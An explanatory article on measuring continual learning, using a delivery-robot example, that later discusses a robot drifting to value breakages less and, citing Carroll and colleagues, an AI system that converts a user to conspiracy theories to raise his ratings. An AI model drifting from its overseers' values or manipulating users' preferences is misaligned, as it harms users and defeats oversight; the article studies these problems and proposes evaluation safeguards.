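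Average accuracy = (1/T) · Σ R(T, i), for i from 1 to T

Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], for i from 2 to T

Suppose the delivery robot learns to tell open doors from closed ones, first with wooden doors, then glass, then steel. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| After training on | Wooden doors | Glass doors | Steel doors |
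|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wooden doors | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| Glass doors | 70 | 88 | 65 |
| Steel doors | 65 | 80 | 92 |

Average accuracy uses only the last row, so it is (65 + 80 + 92)/3 = 79%. Backward transfer compares the last row with the robot's accuracy just after it learned each task: [(65 − 90) + (80 − 88)]/2 = −16.5 points. The result is negative because the robot forgot some of what it had learned. Forward transfer compares the robot's accuracy on each new task, just before training on it, with a baseline of 50%: [(60 − 50) + (65 − 50)]/2 = 12.5 points. The result is positive because learning about earlier doors helped the robot a little with doors it had never seen.

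No single measure is enough, because an agent that never learns anything has nothing to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested several methods on 20 tasks made from rotated images of handwritten digits. Training a separate small network for each task gave a backward transfer of zero, meaning that later tasks had no effect on performance on earlier ones, but an average accuracy of only 0.56. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method stores examples from earlier tasks and adjusts any update that would raise the error on them. It reached an average accuracy of 0.86 and a backward transfer of +0.05, so later tasks slightly improved performance on earlier ones.

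Researchers also use the name "forward transfer" for different quantities. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) mainly defines it as the average accuracy on each new task just after training on it. For the robot, that would be (88 + 92)/2 = 90%, whereas the original formula gives 12.5 points. The 90% describes how well the robot can still learn, while the 12.5 points describe how much it knows before training. A network that has lost plasticity could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

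None of these figures measures how long learning took. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, which gives a learning curve for each task. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) reports the area under such a curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two robots both improve from 60% to 88% on glass doors over 300 examples. When tested every 100 examples, the first scores 60, 84, 87 and 88, and the second scores 60, 70, 78 and 88. The average of the four scores, a rough measure of the area, is 0.80 for the first robot and 0.74 for the second.

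Regret measures how far an agent's performance while learning falls short of a reference, such as the best available model. If the best possible accuracy on glass doors were 90%, the first robot's average regret over these readings would be about 10 points and the second's 16. The robots would score the same on a final test, but the tenants would have noticed the second one making more mistakes while it was learning.

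Benchmarks for language-model agents combine many such demands into a single score. Cai and colleagues built StuLife, which simulates a student's time at university, from choosing courses to sitting final exams. Agents have to remember earlier events and start tasks without a prompt. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model, GPT-5, scored 17.9 out of 100. The score measures only how well an agent meets the designer's objective, so a low score can't show whether the agent was unable to prepare for an exam or had come to prefer something else.

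### When forgetting is the right answer

As the LifeAlign scores illustrated, backward transfer is a fair measure only if the old answers are still correct. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of change. In a virtual drift, the agent meets new kinds of input but the right answers for the old ones stay the same, as when the robot first sees glass doors. In a real drift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when the building's managers decide that a red tag on a door now means "deliver here" instead of "keep out".

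After a real drift, a robot that still scored perfectly on the old test would be delivering to the wrong places. Cossu and colleagues give a similar example from reinforcement learning, in which touching an object first earns a reward of 10 and later brings a punishment. They note that continual learning research has focused on virtual drift and on remembering. A neighbouring field, streaming machine learning, scores an agent only on current data. The agent predicts each new item, learns the right answer, and then trains on it. An agent can do well on this test while losing skills it will need again. Cossu and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test, since even accuracy on an outdated task can show what has changed.

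In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) work out when memory helps an agent and when it hinders it. They measure average lifelong error, an agent's average error on whatever it faces next, and compare two extreme learners. One trains on a mixture of everything it has seen. The other resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on current data. Both make the same number of updates, using the same amount of data per update.

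The advantage of remembering on a task is the fresh learner's average error minus the error of the learner that remembers. It has two parts:

Advantage = −I + (δ_fresh − δ_memory)

The instability, I, is how much worse the learner with memory performs than the fresh learner once both have settled. It can be positive because training on conflicting tasks leads to a compromise that suits none of them perfectly. Each δ is a learner's average extra error while it is still settling. This is usually larger for the fresh learner, which starts from nothing. As a task goes on, the early errors contribute less to the average, but the error from the compromise does not shrink.

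If I is positive, starting afresh is therefore better on tasks longer than a critical length, which equals the total early error that memory prevents divided by I. Suppose remembering old doors prevents a total of 50 errors at the start of a robot's new task but adds 0.05 errors per step in the long run. The critical length is 50/0.05 = 1,000 steps. On a task of 500 steps, memory lowers the average error by 0.05. On a task of 2,000 steps, it raises the average error by 0.025.

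Lanzillota and colleagues tested this with real networks. CLEAR contains photographs of ten kinds of object, whose appearance changed gradually between 2004 and 2014. MD5 is a sequence of five unrelated image collections, and MT10 is a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, here arranged from easy to hard. The figures are average accuracy, or the success rate for MT10:

| Benchmark | Starting afresh | Remembering everything | Advantage of remembering |
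|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.465 | 0.681 | +0.216 |
| MD5 | 0.470 | 0.430 | −0.040 |
| MT10 | 0.514 | 0.274 | −0.240 |

Memory helped a lot when the world changed slowly and hurt when tasks had little in common. On CLEAR, making each task four times as long cut memory's advantage from 0.216 to about 0.10. The advantage never turned negative, which is what the theory predicts when the instability is close to zero.

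A learner can also remember only its most recent tasks. In simulations where the right answer drifted at random, the best number of tasks to remember was 173 when each task lasted one step, 17 when it lasted ten, 2 when it lasted a hundred and 1 when it lasted a thousand. In theory, remembering every task is best if tasks stay within a bounded range, and remembering only the current one is best if they move steadily in one direction. An agent would have to estimate which of these patterns its tasks followed.

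The exact formulas for how these effects grow assume simple, bowl-shaped error curves. The experiments with deep networks support the same mechanisms but don't prove them. The fresh learner gave up both its old weights and its old data, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from each. Lanzillota and colleagues prove that remembering everything is not always best, but not that it is harmful. They also say their conclusions depend on choosing average lifelong error as the objective.

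The choice of measure matters most for rare events, because average lifelong error weights each task by how long it lasts. If fire alarms take up one step in 10,000, completely forgetting how to respond to them adds only 0.0001 to a robot's average error. Losing a rarely needed value, such as refusing dangerous requests, would also barely change the average.

### When learning changes the score

The designer's measures stay the same while the agent learns, but the agent's own values may change. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10 deliveries and causes 2 breakages a day, and after several months of learning it makes 14 and causes 6. Its score is the number of deliveries plus a weight times the number of breakages. The weight was −2 at first, but learning has changed it to −0.5.

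| Values used | Before: 10 deliveries, 2 breakages | After: 14 deliveries, 6 breakages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight, −2 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Learned weight, −0.5 | 9 | 11 | +2 |

The robot has got much worse by its original values but has improved by its present ones. If it scored each day by the values it held that day, it would log 6 for the early days and 11 for the recent ones. This apparent gain of 5 is larger than the change in either row because it mixes a change in behaviour with a change in scoring. The new behaviour lowered the score by 4 points under the original values, and the new weight then added 9.

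The robot makes 4 more deliveries and 4 more breakages a day in the later period, so the two periods score equally if each breakage has a weight of −1, cancelling out one delivery. Anyone who thinks a breakage cancels out more than one delivery will say that the robot got worse, and more precise counting can't settle the disagreement because it is about how much a breakage should count.

The table also doesn't show whether the new weight is a mistake. If the robot used to carry glassware and now carries padded parcels of clothes, −0.5 may describe the harm better than −2 did. If the parcels are the same and the robot has only learned that rushing brings more successful deliveries, the change looks like drift, even though the table would be identical.

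Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, reach the same conclusion about people whose preferences an AI system can change. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. By Bob's original values, it should never have started. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard.

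### Choosing which values to score by

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards an AI system could use to serve someone whose values change. They found a serious problem with each:

| Values that judge the outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's initial values | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| The values held at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
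| The final values | Ignores how the person felt before the change |
| The values the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| The values held at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May leave the AI with little it can do |
| The present values, looking only one step ahead | Misses long-term harm, as with clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
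| Every set the person could come to hold, all of which must rate the result at least as well as doing nothing | May allow only doing nothing |

Existing systems already use these standards, at least approximately. Recommendation systems that learn from each click resemble the second standard, because the clicks come from users as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare training language models on human ratings to the third, because people judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may already have flattered or misled them.

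For the delivery robot, the simplest remedy is to keep scoring by the original values. Its makers could store the weight of −2 where the robot can't change it and apply it to every period. This would have exposed the drop from 6 to 2 immediately. But as with any frozen evaluator, any errors in the old weight would remain. If the robot now carries padded clothes, the makers would keep counting a reasonable change as a failure.

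An agent can also lose its original values while pursuing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become one. He will then wish he hadn't, but the outcome will still count as a success when scored by his original values.

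The makers could instead score by several value sets and look for changes that do well on all of them, without having to decide which set is right. A robot that made 13 deliveries with 2 breakages would improve from 6 to 9 by the original weight and from 9 to 12 by the learned one. The robot that made 14 deliveries with 6 breakages would fail, because its score falls by the original weight even though it rises by the learned one.

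This works well when some changes count as improvements under every value set, but it gives each value set a veto. Suppose the robot could also come to value an empty corridor above everything else. Any extra delivery would then count as a loss under that value set, and the makers would have to reject even the robot with 13 deliveries. They could exclude such a strange value set, but they would be using their own values to decide which ones count. Pettigrew's weighted average would remove the veto, but the result would depend on how much each value set counts. Counting the two value sets equally gives a weight of −1.25, which makes the change from 10 and 2 to 14 and 6 a loss of one point. Counting the learned values slightly more would make it a gain.

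An outside measure does not depend on the robot's values. Suppose the makers earn €4 for each delivery and pay €6 in compensation for each breakage. Their daily income falls from €28 to €20, so they conclude that the robot got worse. If an insurer then agrees to pay half of each claim, the same two days bring in €34 and €38, and the robot seems to have improved, even though it broke just as many of the tenants' parcels. Money is a stable unit, but this measure includes only the costs that reach the makers.

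Asking the tenants would cover more of what matters, but the robot can change their standards too. After a year of broken parcels, they may have stopped ordering anything fragile and given up complaining. Their ratings would then rise even if the robot's handling had not improved. The makers could ask people in a similar building without a robot to judge the same deliveries, which would show how far the tenants' standards had moved. But the tenants might also have learned something those people have not, such as which breakages are easy to fix.

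Whichever standard the makers choose, they need to keep the daily counts of deliveries and breakages as well as the scores. A score of 6 could mean 10 deliveries with 2 breakages or 6 deliveries with none. With only the scores, nobody could later rescore the robot's early days under a different weight.
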